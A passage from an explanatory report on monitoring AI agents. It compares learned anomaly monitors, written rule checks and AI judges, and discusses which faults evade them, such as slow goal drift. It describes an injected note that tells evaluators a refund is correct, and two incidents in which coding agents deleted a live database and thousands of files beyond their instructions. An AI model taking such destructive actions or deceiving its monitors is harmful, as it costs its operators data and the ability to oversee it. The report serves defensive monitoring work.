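Dubey improved detection by adding nine numerical features that describe the content of tool replies, such as how closely a reply resembles the query and whether its format is valid. Detection of planted content faults rose from 27% to 58% of 313 runs, and detection of behavioural faults rose slightly. The new features made no difference where the corruption left the text of the reply unchanged. The monitor also still cannot detect a wrong price in a valid format.

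The monitor did much worse on natural failures than on planted ones. Dubey ran an agent 30 times without planting failures, at a high temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. Eleven runs failed: seven stopped without an answer, three contained an invented count, and one blended retrieved material without support. The monitor flagged one of the three invented counts, and its scores ranked the failures as a group no better than chance. A written check of a few lines found all seven silent stops. Eleven failures are too few for firm conclusions, but they are a good reason not to use the table above to predict how the monitor would perform in a live system.

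### Recalibration after every change

A baseline describes one agent in one setting. Dubey fitted the monitor to runs by Qwen2.5-7B, then used it on runs by Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks, tools and planted faults. It flagged 75% of the healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.527. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) When Dubey refitted the monitor on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885, so the poor detection had come from the mismatched baseline.

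The running sum probably makes this worse because it is designed to add up small, persistent differences. If a new model writes slightly longer messages or takes slightly more time over each step, every prediction will be a little off, and the sum will include those differences too.

A monitor moved to new data sometimes still ranks runs well even though its alarm threshold no longer works, so AUROC alone can mislead an operator. Dubey applied the monitor to AFTraj-2K, another public collection, and got a respectable AUROC of 0.745. But with the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it flagged only 4.8% of the failed runs. Most of these runs also ended within three steps of the fault, which left the sum little time to grow.

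Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found the same problem with a different kind of monitor. It compares a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it works, with a baseline from successful runs. This detected failures better than comparing text did, but the baseline stopped working when the agent changed. They conclude that each deployment needs its own calibration and periodic rechecks.

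A change of prompt or data format may be enough to make a threshold raise false alarms. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a monitor that scores replies by their similarity to other text. The researchers chose thresholds that raised no alarm on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. After they changed the request templates and the format of the source documents, the same rule flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from one model (8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (36%). Because they made both changes at once, the experiment can't show which one caused the false alarms.

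The safest policy is to start a new baseline whenever the model, a prompt or a tool changes. The refund shop should collect healthy runs from the new version before it goes live, for instance by running it on last month's cases with the payment tool disconnected. The shop should also log the model, prompt and tool versions with every call, partly so that it can tell which runs belong to which baseline. If alarms jump on a day when the shop changed nothing, it should check which model has been answering.

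Learning a baseline from past runs takes very little computing. It is harder to find runs that someone can vouch for, and any unnoticed errors in them become part of the baseline. Some errors may be tolerable. Naagarajan and Streif found that their monitor stayed useful when about 30% of its supposedly healthy runs were unnoticed failures, and that its calibration was stable with as few as five trusted runs. However, they tested it on benchmark tasks, and it had access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model from a provider usually don't have.

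Recalibration isn't always enough, either. When Dubey built a baseline from healthy runs at the same high temperature as the 30 unplanted runs, the monitor still flagged 36% of the healthy runs. If an agent's healthy runs vary a great deal, an operator can't learn much from a departure from them.

### Why slow drift escapes

The running sum catches modest changes that last, but Dubey found that slow drift from the goal escaped every monitor that relied on the surprise of single steps. Abrupt changes of goal were much easier to detect, so the difficulty comes from how slowly the goal changes.

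The monitor subtracts the allowance k from each step's score, so small surprises don't accumulate. If drift raises the average score to 0.4 and k is 0.5, the running sum loses 0.1 per step on average and keeps falling back to zero, however long the run lasts. If k were 0.1, the sum would gain 0.3 per step on average and pass a threshold of 4 after about 14 steps. But ordinary noise in healthy runs would also accumulate, and the operator would have to raise the threshold to keep false alarms down.

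The other reason is that the network predicts each step from the ones before it. If an agent's messages drift gradually from the customer's refund to general advice about kettles, each message is close to the last, so the predictions shift too and the surprise stays low. Comparing the whole run with itself detected this drift only weakly in Dubey's tests.

Drift can also happen over weeks, across many runs. Suppose the agent gradually becomes more generous and the average refund rises by 1% a week. After a year it is 68% higher. Comparing refunds with a baseline that the shop refits every month on recent runs will never reveal this increase, because each month looks much like the one before. The detection tool that AWS recommends also adapts to trends, and AWS suggests a separate check on the bill to catch gradual increases.

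So the shop has to refit its baseline after each change, and each refit can hide a change the shop would want to know about. A sensible precaution is to keep the old baselines, compare the new one with them, and have a person explain the difference. If the new model's average refund is 9% higher and nobody can say why, the increase is worth investigating before the shop accepts the new baseline.

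### PrefixGuard: learning from how past runs ended

A company that knows which past runs succeeded can train a monitor on both successful and failed runs. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 62,227 runs from four benchmarks, which are public collections of test tasks. The tasks included web browsing, customer service and command-line work.

PrefixGuard turns each step into a record of the action, the tool, its inputs, the result and the status. It assigns the record to one of 16 or 32 event types that it learns during training. After each step, a small recurrent network updates the estimated probability that the run will end in failure within, say, the next three steps. A language model helps decide how to extract the fields from the logs once, before training, but isn't called to score steps.

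In the training data, the last few steps of a failed run are labelled "failure is near" and its earlier steps "not near", so nobody has to mark which step was wrong. The monitor therefore learns what tends to happen shortly before a failed run ends, which may be well after the mistake. In one failed customer-service run, an agent had to restore picture messaging on a phone. It called a tool that did not exist and kept repeating repairs, but never changed the phone's network mode. PrefixGuard raised its alarm at step 13 of 20.

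With thresholds set to flag 10% of successful runs, PrefixGuard detected between 56.1% of failed runs (on WebArena, the browsing benchmark) and 93.0% (on τ²-Bench, the customer-service one), averaged over several warning periods. The false alarm rate on τ²-Bench was slightly above the 10% target, at 10.8% to 13.1%. Results depended heavily on the length of the warning period. When Huang and colleagues set PrefixGuard to predict failure within three steps on τ²-Bench, it caught 99.7% of failed runs, with about a sixth of the run left on average. When they set it to predict failure at any later step, it caught 87.8%, with more than half of the run left.

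The PrefixGuard paper also tests three older log monitors that learn only from successful runs. Two of them detected between 8% and 56% of failed runs on three of the benchmarks. The third flagged every failed run on those benchmarks, but with only 4% to 8% of the run remaining. This suggests that knowing which past runs failed helps mainly with early warning. But the comparison is uneven, because the older monitors worked from simplified codes for each step while PrefixGuard had the full record.

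A monitor that learns from outcomes may partly be learning how long failed runs tend to be. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on unfinished runs. On a set of coding tasks, where failed runs tended to be shorter, the size of the run alone gave an AUROC of 0.794 a quarter of the way through. Adding information about how the steps depended on one another changed this by 0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, the number of steps at the quarter mark reveals the final length, and a live monitor can't tell when a quarter of the run has passed. On a set of customer-service tasks, no method reached 0.70 at any stage. Naagarajan and Streif split similar tasks by subject and found that failed runs were longer for an airline and slightly shorter for a shop. Anyone considering a learned monitor should first check how well a plain step count does on their own runs.

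PrefixGuard's hardest requirement to meet is runs labelled with their outcomes. Its smallest training set had 4,233. Benchmarks come with programs that check the final result, but a shop has no such program for most of its work. The 84-dollar refund would be labelled a success unless someone found it, and the customer has no reason to complain. A run can also succeed and still break a rule. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful retail runs against five written rules and found that 21 broke at least one. One rule, for example, was that an order's status had to allow the agent's change. A monitor trained only on outcomes learns to treat those runs as good.

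Every task in PrefixGuard's test data also appeared in its training data, in different runs, so its performance on unfamiliar tasks and agents is unmeasured.

### TraceAegis: learning the normal order of tool calls

Many business agents follow a fairly fixed routine. A refund agent, for example, looks up the order, fetches the policy and then pays, so a run that pays first is suspicious even if its text looks normal. The monitor in *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns such routines from gateway logs of normal runs. It needs only the inputs, outputs and order of the tool calls, so it can work on a rented agent whose prompts and reasoning the customer can't read.

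One of the test agents in TraceAegis directs patients to the right clinic. It fetches a list of symptoms, asks for suitable departments, and then gets a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may contact them in either order. TraceAegis sorts the tools into levels, according to which calls come before which, and treats tools on the same level as interchangeable. It then cuts each run into short units such as "symptoms, recommendation, orthopaedics", so it doesn't need an example of every combination, as a monitor that memorised whole sequences would.

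A language model then writes a rule for each unit from the examples. If past patients with knee pain and arm pain went to orthopaedics, the rule lists both as reasons to go there. To check a new run, TraceAegis first looks for units that never occurred in normal runs. If it finds none, a language model checks whether the run meets the conditions in the rules. For example, sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry triggers an alarm.

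The cutting into units turned out to be essential. Without it, F1 for the clinic agent fell from 0.948 to 0.499 with one of the language models. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of anomalies found, and 1 is perfect.)

Liu and colleagues tested this on the clinic agent and on one that submits purchase requests, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. The best F1 was 0.965 for the clinic agent and 0.936 for the purchasing agent. The published figures imply that each test used about 300 normal runs, and that the monitor wrongly flagged about 10 of them (3%) for the clinic agent and 18 (6%) for the purchasing agent. A larger share of the alarms would be false in a live system, where abnormal runs make up less than half of all runs.

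For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis found all 150 runs in which the calls were in the wrong order, with each of five language models. When the order was familiar but the content was wrong, as when a request for a service went to the equipment department, it found between 64 and 130 of 150 runs, depending on the model. This is a milder form of Dubey's pattern. For the clinic agent, however, the monitor did about as well on content as on order, and with the better models it did slightly better on content.

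A learned monitor can catch wrong content if the log contains two values that normally go together, such as symptoms and departments. The price of a returned item and the refund amount also go together, so this kind of monitor might catch the 84-dollar refund if the earlier refunds were right.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company on an agent that searches code for security flaws. The company's testers tampered with the agent's routine, for example by making it write its report before it had verified the findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such anomalies. Liu and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate for this test, so it is hard to say how disruptive the monitor would be in daily use.

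TraceAegis suits agents that follow a routine. A coding agent may call its tools in a different order every day, so a monitor that flags every new sequence would flag most of its work. New runs can also add relations between tools to TraceAegis's baseline of normal behaviour, but they can't remove old ones. If the shop abolishes a step or forbids a once-acceptable shortcut, it has to rebuild the baseline from runs under the new policy. The order check could in principle work during a run, but Liu and colleagues present the method as a way to analyse traces afterwards.

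### What data each monitor needs

The results of the three can't be ranked because their tasks, faults and measures differ. Their data requirements are easier to compare.

| Monitor | Past runs it learns from | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Dubey's running sum | At least 15 healthy runs of the current version, and preferably many more | Text, timing, length and errors for every step |
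| PrefixGuard | Thousands of runs, each marked as a success or a failure | The action, tool, inputs, result and status of every step |
| TraceAegis | Normal runs of a settled routine (1,300 per agent in the published data) | Inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, from a gateway |

A shop can't use PrefixGuard for a refund agent in its first month, because there are too few runs and hardly any known outcomes. The shop could start with a running sum and a simple list of permitted call orders, which a staff member can write in an afternoon for three tools. PrefixGuard becomes realistic when a company has a lot of similar work and an independent way to learn how each run turned out, such as software tests that a code change must pass.

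## Written checks and AI judges

A learned monitor can detect that a refund is unusual. A shop can check whether the amount is right with a few lines of code that compare it with the price of the returned item. This is a *written check*, a fixed test that gives the same verdict on the same record. It needs no baseline, so a new model doesn't invalidate it, but someone has to decide what to test. An *AI judge* is a second model that reads a trace and gives a verdict. It can assess things that are hard to put into code, such as whether a complaint describes damage, but it is slower and less dependable.

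### Four checks for the refund agent

The first check is a permission rule that software applies before the agent acts. When the agent requests a payment, the payment gateway compares the amount with the current limit and checks for staff approval. This rule would have held the 230-dollar coat refund until someone approved it, but let the 84-dollar refund through, because the agent may pay up to 200 dollars on its own.

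The shop can catch the 84-dollar refund by recomputing the total from the tool results the run received, which gives 48 dollars. If it compares the two amounts before the payment call goes out, it can block the wrong refund. But if the order record contained the wrong price, recomputing would give the same wrong amount the agent got.

Another check tests whether the agent made every call the task requires. A refund, for example, requires an order lookup, a policy lookup and a payment. If the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way but never called the payment tool, it fails this check. The check can detect a missing call only when the agent tries to finish, because the agent may still make the call before then.

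The shop can also check whether each tool result has a form that the tool can return. An order lookup returns either a record with an order number, items and prices, or a message that no such order exists. An error page or half a record fits neither form. A check like this might have stopped the model in Wu's system that turned a saved error page into industry news. It would not catch a wrong price in a complete record.

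### How AgentSpec expresses and enforces rules

An engineer can write such checks directly into the agent's software, but the rules end up scattered through the code. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language that keeps them in one readable place. Each rule names a trigger (the event that activates it), one or more conditions to check, and what to do if all the conditions are true. In the paper's example, when an agent tries to transfer money to someone who isn't a family member, the software asks the user to confirm first.

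The shop's permission rule might look like this:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger
    refund_payment
check
    amount_above_limit
    !staff_approved
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Each name under "check" refers to a short function, usually in Python, that returns true or false. The last part, `user_inspection`, pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses the action. The shop would have to send that request to a member of staff, not the customer. AgentSpec can also stop the run, carry out an action the operator chose in advance, or tell the model which rule it is about to break and have it plan again.

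AgentSpec can intervene before an action, after its result arrives and when the agent finishes. This suits the shop, which should apply the permission rule and do the recomputation before the payment, check the form of the result after each tool call, and check at the end that the agent made the required calls.

The checks add very little delay. For an agent that writes and runs code, evaluating the conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, while the agent's runs took about 25 seconds. Asking a person or a model takes much longer, but this happens only when a rule applies.

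Wang, Poskitt and Sun also tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot that received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a hazard category. With hand-written rules, it carried out none, but its success on harmless tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules covered the same hazard categories as the test, so the result is weak evidence of how well AgentSpec would prevent dangers that nobody thought of.

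### Checks and a learned monitor on the same runs

Dubey compared written checks with the learned monitor on the same runs and labels. In each task, an agent had to use tools to collect figures and then state a total. One check recomputed the total, and another tested whether the agent had made the required calls. Dubey ran the agent at the normal temperature setting (0.2) and at a high one (0.9).

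| Runs | Recomputed total | With the required-call test | False alarms from checks | Learned monitor | Its false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal setting | 60% of failures | 96% | 0 of 63 healthy runs | 54% of failures | 11 of 63 |
| High setting | 65% | 96% | 0 of 38 | 40% | 6 of 38 |

The recomputation alone detected about as many failures as the monitor did at the normal setting and stopped no healthy runs, though sixty-three runs are too few to establish a false alarm rate of zero. The required-call test made the larger difference, since more than a third of the failures were detected only because the agent had skipped a call.

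This comparison favours the checks, because Dubey wrote them after looking at failures from the normal-setting runs. Dubey therefore collected another 120 runs on new tasks and applied the checks unchanged. The recomputation alone caught 54% of the failures, and adding the required-call test raised this to 93%. Neither flagged any of the 64 healthy runs. The checks found all 36 arithmetic errors but only four of the eight runs with invented figures. When Llama 3.1 8B ran the same tasks, the unchanged checks caught all 110 failures and flagged none of the ten healthy runs. The learned monitor had needed a new baseline when Dubey moved it to that model.

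Dubey tested a check on the form of tool results across a much larger collection of runs. The check flagged none of the 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46% of the runs with corrupted input and 44% of the loops, but none of the other planted faults. Of its 218 alarms, 215 came within one step of the fault.

The detection rates probably depend heavily on the tasks, which have one total to recompute and a known list of calls. Support desk work is less structured. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk that handles refunds, wrote eight rules for it, and planted six types of fault in correct runs. The rules caught every fault of four types, including refunds of the wrong amount and refunds without an eligibility check. They caught no faults of the other two types, in which the agent either fetched the order twice and never read the policy or added an invented promise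 to its reply.

Mohammadi later added a rule that required the calls to occur in a set order. It caught all 50 runs in which the policy went unread and raised no false alarms on scripted healthy runs. But when a language model drove the agent, the same rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules had passed. A real agent may reach an acceptable result by a different route, so a required-call test should list only the calls that the task requires.

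### Someone has to write the specification

Written checks test only what someone has specified. Writing the checks for a refund takes an afternoon, but a company with fifty agents and a hundred pages of policy needs months, and it has to redo part of the work whenever the policy changes. A learned monitor avoids this work because it needs only examples.

The company usually has a specification already, because it has written its policy into the agent's prompt. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this a "Pretty Please" request because the text may guide the model, but nothing guarantees that the model complies. The paper recommends enforcing rules in code wherever they can be stated exactly.

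A few rules can be useful even without the rest of a long policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested small Python checks that examined a tool call's inputs and the state of the database before the call ran. The checks raised both the agent's success rate and its safety. An agent that is stopped from making a wrong change may still have time to make the right one, which could explain the higher success rate.

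A language model can also draft the rules, with mixed results. Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write rules for the household robot. Of what the rules flagged, 96% was dangerous, but the rules caught only 71% of the dangers. One rule banned all pouring, which would have stopped the robot from watering a plant. Another would have let the robot put a kettle full of wine on a stove.

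*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes software that has a model turn a written policy into rules, then tests the rules with ordinary code before using them. The software had to repair or reject 37% of the draft rules for the airline tasks of τ²-Bench, and 13% for the retail tasks, because of structural defects. In one case, the policy said to authenticate the customer before any action. The draft rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could start.

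With the defective rules repaired or removed, the share of database-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. These figures cover only the clauses that Yu and colleagues encoded for scoring. However, in a separate set of banking tasks with no attack, the agent's success rate fell from 79.2% to 70.8% under the rules.

Audit logs can also help find rules that are well formed but wrong. Yu and colleagues looked for these by replaying the rules over recorded runs. During development, one rule would have refused 95.9% of a tool's calls in successful runs. The refund shop could replay a new rule over last month's traces and have an employee review every good refund it would have blocked.

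But a replay can't settle what the policy means. The airline's policy required the customer to confirm changes, and under a more permissive reading of that clause, the agent's original violation rate drops from 66.3% to 36.8%. Someone at the company has to decide which reading is right. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which generates workflows from policies, warns that the workflows may copy errors in the policy or add restrictions that aren't in it, and says the policy's owners must review them. So automatic drafting replaces much of the writing with reviewing, which is quicker but still requires someone who knows the business.

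Some requirements are hard to check with code, however well they are written. A simple comparison of fields can't show that a sightseeing tour isn't a conference activity, or that a reply promises something the shop never offered.

### How an AI judge works

For the refund agent, a judge might receive the customer's message, the refund policy, and every step of the run with its tool results. It might also receive instructions to compare each step with the policy, and each statement in the final message with the tool results. It then writes a verdict in a fixed format that other software can read: fault or no fault, the number of the faulty step, a reason, and perhaps a confidence between 0 and 1.

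Mohammadi used the simulated support desk to measure how much the input and the instructions matter. The test set had 100 healthy runs and 300 runs with one planted fault each. The judge was a small open-weight model with 14 billion parameters.

At first the judge received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, a common setup because it costs little to run. For four of the six fault types, the reply was identical in the faulty and healthy versions of the run. The judge flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type, but it flagged the healthy versions equally often, so it was not detecting the faults. An operator who tested this judge only on faulty runs would have mistaken those flags for partial success.

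Mohammadi then gave the same model every step and told it to check each one. It flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 healthy runs. When Mohammadi gave it every step but told it to assess only the reply, it found 138 of the 200.

Even the step-by-step judge rarely checked the reply. In 50 runs the agent had added an invented promise, in one of four wordings. The judge caught one wording in all eight runs that used it, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. It passed, for example, a reply that said "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no such subscription appeared in the trace. Asking the judge a separate question about the reply might help, but Mohammadi did not test this. A smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, was useless because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

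Planted faults again made the task look easier than it is. In 60 runs with a language model driving the agent, the rules flagged 13. The step-by-step judge flagged six of those and four others.

The cost of judging depends on how often the judge reads the trace. Suppose each step adds 600 tokens. Judging a ten-step run once, at the end, means reading 6,000 tokens. A judge that rereads the whole trace after every step reads 600 tokens, then 1,200, and so on, for a total of 33,000. Providers may charge less for text that a model has recently processed, but the judge still has to produce ten verdicts.

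*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the time and cost per verdict, at May 2026 prices. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 26 seconds and cost 0.3 cents, while Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.3 seconds and cost 0.2 cents. Judging every step of a 12-step run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cost about 4 cents, which few teams would mind, but it would add about five minutes if the agent had to wait for each verdict.

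### How accurate judges are

Dubey tested a judge built on Gemini 2.5 Flash on 161 labelled prompts from real agent runs. Its detection rate was 54.8% and its false alarm rate was 5.2%. The judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted input. On the same data, the learned monitor caught every corrupted input, though it did much worse with bad content elsewhere. A judge can easily recognise that advice about kettles doesn't answer a refund request, but it has more trouble with a corrupted record, probably because it has no clean copy for comparison.

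Stronger models do better on some questions. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a judge built on GPT-5.6 Terra decided whether an agent working at a computer had noticed an error. It agreed with people on 89% of 36 runs by one agent and 92% of 49 runs by another. This was fairly easy to judge, though, because the agents wrote out their reasoning before every action.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested current judges on JudgeBench, a collection of paired answers in which one of each pair is correct. Claude Opus 5.5 picked the correct answer 94.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 with reasoning 93.1%, and GPT-5.6 without reasoning 84.4%. The best judges are therefore very good at comparing two finished answers. Monitoring is harder because the monitor reads one long run, has nothing to compare it with, and must often work out what the agent should have done.

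A study of complete customer-service runs was less encouraging. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) collected 2,160 runs on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench. When an AI judge read the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, in only 56.2% of runs.

Two people independently labelled 120 of the runs and confirmed 11 in which the agent made a database change that the policy forbade. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation that did not qualify for cancellation. The conversation was smooth and polite, and the judge passed it. Across several versions of its input, the judge passed 10 or 11 of the 11 forbidden changes, and giving it the policy or the full transcript made no real difference. A stronger model still passed six. When given the policy,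 it caught all 11 but also rejected most of the correct runs.

A simple check caught all 11 without calling a model. It compared whether the task called for a change with whether the agent had made one. The benchmark specified which tasks called for a change, but a live airline would need a rule that works out from the booking whether a cancellation is allowed. Im's result is therefore good evidence that judges miss forbidden actions, but weaker evidence that a real company could write a check that catches them all.

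Im also tested safeguards that reviewed a summary of the evidence before each database change. They did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the runs that Im traced, the summary left out the order's status and whether the customer had authenticated, so the safeguards rejected valid requests. An operator who shortens traces to save money on a judge could easily leave out evidence the judge needs.

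### Judges trained for the task

General models learn to write helpful answers, but few of their training examples involve finding the faulty step in another agent's run. Training a small model on such examples can make it a much better judge.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with about 32,000 good runs. They changed one step in each and had a language model continue from there as if nothing had happened. Some changes made the task fail, some added pointless steps, and some had the agent carry on when it should have stopped. Because they chose which step to change, the researchers knew where each fault began without asking people to label it. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on most of the good and faulty runs.

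The trained judge, TrajAD, found 82.5% of the faulty runs, and 82.9% of its alarms were right. Before training, the same model found 69.0%. Training helped much more with locating the fault. TrajAD identified the exact step and described the error acceptably in 53.8% of cases, up from 5.5%. No other untrained model in the test exceeded 10%, but all of them were small, so the test doesn't show how TrajAD compares with a leading model. All the faults were artificial. On a type of task absent from its training data, TrajAD detected faults almost as well as a version trained on that type, but it located 38% of them, compared with 53% for that version.

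Zhang and colleagues trained their judge, AgentForesight-7B, for use during a run. After every step, it must either let the agent continue or raise an alarm, without seeing what comes next. Its target is the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction could still have led to success. In the first stage of training, the model saw pairs of unfinished runs that differed by one step. The right verdict was "continue" just before the decisive error and "alarm" just after it. In the second stage, the model earned more reward for getting closer to the correct step and for naming the responsible agent.

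The main benefit was fewer false alarms. AgentForesight-7B flagged 2.4% of healthy runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged 43.2% and GPT-4.1 flagged 85.8%. Judging every step gives a model many chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of healthy steps and its mistakes were independent, it would stop 46% of healthy 12-step runs. Ordinary training on the same examples produced a judge that flagged 37.9% of healthy runs, so the training method mattered as well as the data.

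AgentForesight-7B raised an alarm in 125 of 163 failed runs (77%) and identified the decisive step in 59.5%, slightly more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 54.0%. The runs came from AFTraj-2K. Dubey's running sum did badly on that collection, partly because most failed runs ended soon after the error. This is less of a problem for an AI judge because it reads the text.

The judge may perform less well in a live system. It was clearly weaker on web research and general tool use, which are closer to what most business agents do, than on mathematics and coding. Many of the faults were planted, and GPT-5.4 labeled the decisive step in runs that failed naturally, so the score partly measures agreement with another model. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their judge with the strongest models of late 2026. A company that wants to train its own judge would need hundreds of failed runs with the faulty step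 marked, or a way to plant realistic faults in successful runs.

### Layering

An operator can save most of the cost of an AI judge by calling it only when a cheaper method flags a possible error. Written checks run on every step because they take almost no compute, and a failed check is usually clear enough to act on without the judge. A learned monitor scores the same steps. If the score is below a threshold, the agent continues. Otherwise, the judge reads the trace and decides whether to raise an alarm.

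Dubey used simulated runs to estimate the effect of calling the judge only when the monitor flags suspicious behavior. With a judge assumed to detect 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of healthy cases, this took 8% of the calls needed to judge every step and kept 82% of the detection. With the rates measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 54.8% and 5.2%, it took 6% of the calls but kept only 43% of the detection.

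This is likely because judging every step gives a weak judge several chances to catch a fault. If the judge misses a fault 45% of the time and its misses are independent, it will miss the same fault all five times only 2% of the time. A layered system may call the judge only once. In practice a judge tends to repeat its mistakes, as Im's consistent but often wrong judge did, so judging every step would probably help less than the simulation suggests. The simulation also generated the monitor's input data directly, without a real agent. The 43% is better read as a warning against assuming a good judge than as a forecast for any particular system.

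Another way to layer judges is to run a cheap one first and send only the uncertain cases to a better one. Subramanian tested this with decision models, which are fast and inexpensive because they answer a fixed question with a probability and write no explanation. When the probability was close to 50%, the software passed the item to Claude Opus 5.5. On LLMBar, a test of whether answers follow instructions, the system matched Opus's accuracy while sending it only 17% of the items. On JudgeBench, where correctness is harder to verify, the system was about three points less accurate than Opus even after sending it 41% of the items. Both tests use single answers, so the savings on agent traces may differ.

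The choice of cheap judge also affects security, because a trace contains text that customers wrote. A customer could add a sentence telling any evaluator that the refund is correct. When Subramanian appended such a note to wrong answers, it reversed under 5% of correct verdicts for five decision models, but 17% to 49% for the other nine. The figure for Opus was 0.4%. The note would not affect a written check that compares 84 with 48.

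The judge never reviews failures that the first layer misses, whatever that layer is. In Dubey's measurements, the judge was best at recognising drift from the goal, but the learned monitor misses slow drift, so the layered system would seldom call the judge when it would be most useful. The refund shop could reduce this problem by also sending the judge a random sample of runs that the first layer did not flag, and every run with a refund above, say, 150 dollars. In those cases, it should run the judge before the payment and accept the delay.

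## Alerts in time: delay, false alarms and human review

An *alert* is a message that asks a person or another program to act on a run that a monitor has flagged. The shop paid the 84-dollar refund at 10:31. If an AI judge flags the run at noon, the alert may help the shop recover the money, but it can't prevent the payment. Too many alerts can also cause delay, because staff who get 5,000 a day are unlikely to read the important one in time.

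### What real time means

People often call a system "real time" if it responds within seconds. No fixed number of seconds works for monitoring agents, because some damage is permanent almost at once and some builds up over weeks. It is more useful to define real time by the harm that the operator wants to prevent. Monitoring is in real time if

logging delay + scoring delay + review delay + stopping delay < time to harm

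The *time to harm* runs from the start of the wrong action until its damage becomes hard to undo. The logging delay lasts until the record of the action reaches the monitor, and the scoring delay then lasts until the monitor produces a verdict. The review delay includes the time an alert waits in a queue, and it is zero if software acts on the verdict without human review. The stopping delay lasts until the agent's tools have stopped.

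Suppose the shop's records take 5 seconds to arrive and its judge takes 26 seconds. The alert then waits 40 minutes for a member of staff, who needs 5 minutes to decide and 10 seconds to cancel the payment, for a total of about 46 minutes. If the payment software sends refunds to the bank once a day at 18:00, staff can cancel the 84-dollar refund hours before it is sent, so the system works in real time. If the software sends refunds immediately, staff would be too late to stop this one. A faster judge would hardly help, since it could save at most 26 seconds.

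### Two deletions

Two incidents from 2026 show how short the time to harm can be.

On 24 April, a coding agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in the test environment of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held both the live customer database and the backups. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a single request to the hosting company, Railway, deleted everything in nine seconds without requiring confirmation.

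The deletion was well documented, and Crane published the exact request, including the volume's identifier. But the request was valid and Railway's software carried it out like any other, so it produced no error to set off an ordinary alarm. Within ten minutes, Crane had noticed the deletion and publicly contacted Railway's chief executive. That is quick by most standards, but far too slow to stop a deletion that took nine seconds.

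More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. The newest backup he could use was three months old, and customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Railway recovered the data two days after the deletion. Nobody at PocketOS could have counted on that, and the recovery did not undo the weekend's disruption.

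The other incident is less certain because it rests on one developer's account. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the developer described it in a Reddit post that has since disappeared. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest version in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

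The developer had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to refresh a test copy of a project. An existing script could not do this, so the agent wrote its own to delete the old copy. The copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them and deleted the files there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were files in the old copy and 48,218 were live files. The script also damaged the project's local version history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent had already completed ten related tasks without trouble, and the developer had told it not to change the original files.

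The script ran for 103 seconds and deleted about 468 live files a second on average. The agent didn't tell the developer that it had broken something until the script had finished. If the deletions came at an even pace, nearly 4,700 live files would have been lost even if software had stopped the script after ten seconds, and a person who took two minutes to answer an alert would have been too late to save any.

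Both incidents would be hard to catch with a monitor that scores one step at a time. Each deletion appears in a trace as a single tool call, either a request to a hosting company or a command to run a script. The monitor receives the result when the damage is done, and a running sum needs several suspicious steps to reach its threshold. The script's own count was useful evidence afterwards, but it could have limited the damage only if another program had been reading it and been able to stop the script.

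### Holding an action or analysing it later

An operator can make the agent wait for a check or let it continue while the analysis runs. A *holding check* stops an action from starting until the action passes. AgentSpec's rules work this way, and so does the permission rule in the shop's payment gateway. Every check delays the agent a little, but a correct verdict always comes before the action starts.

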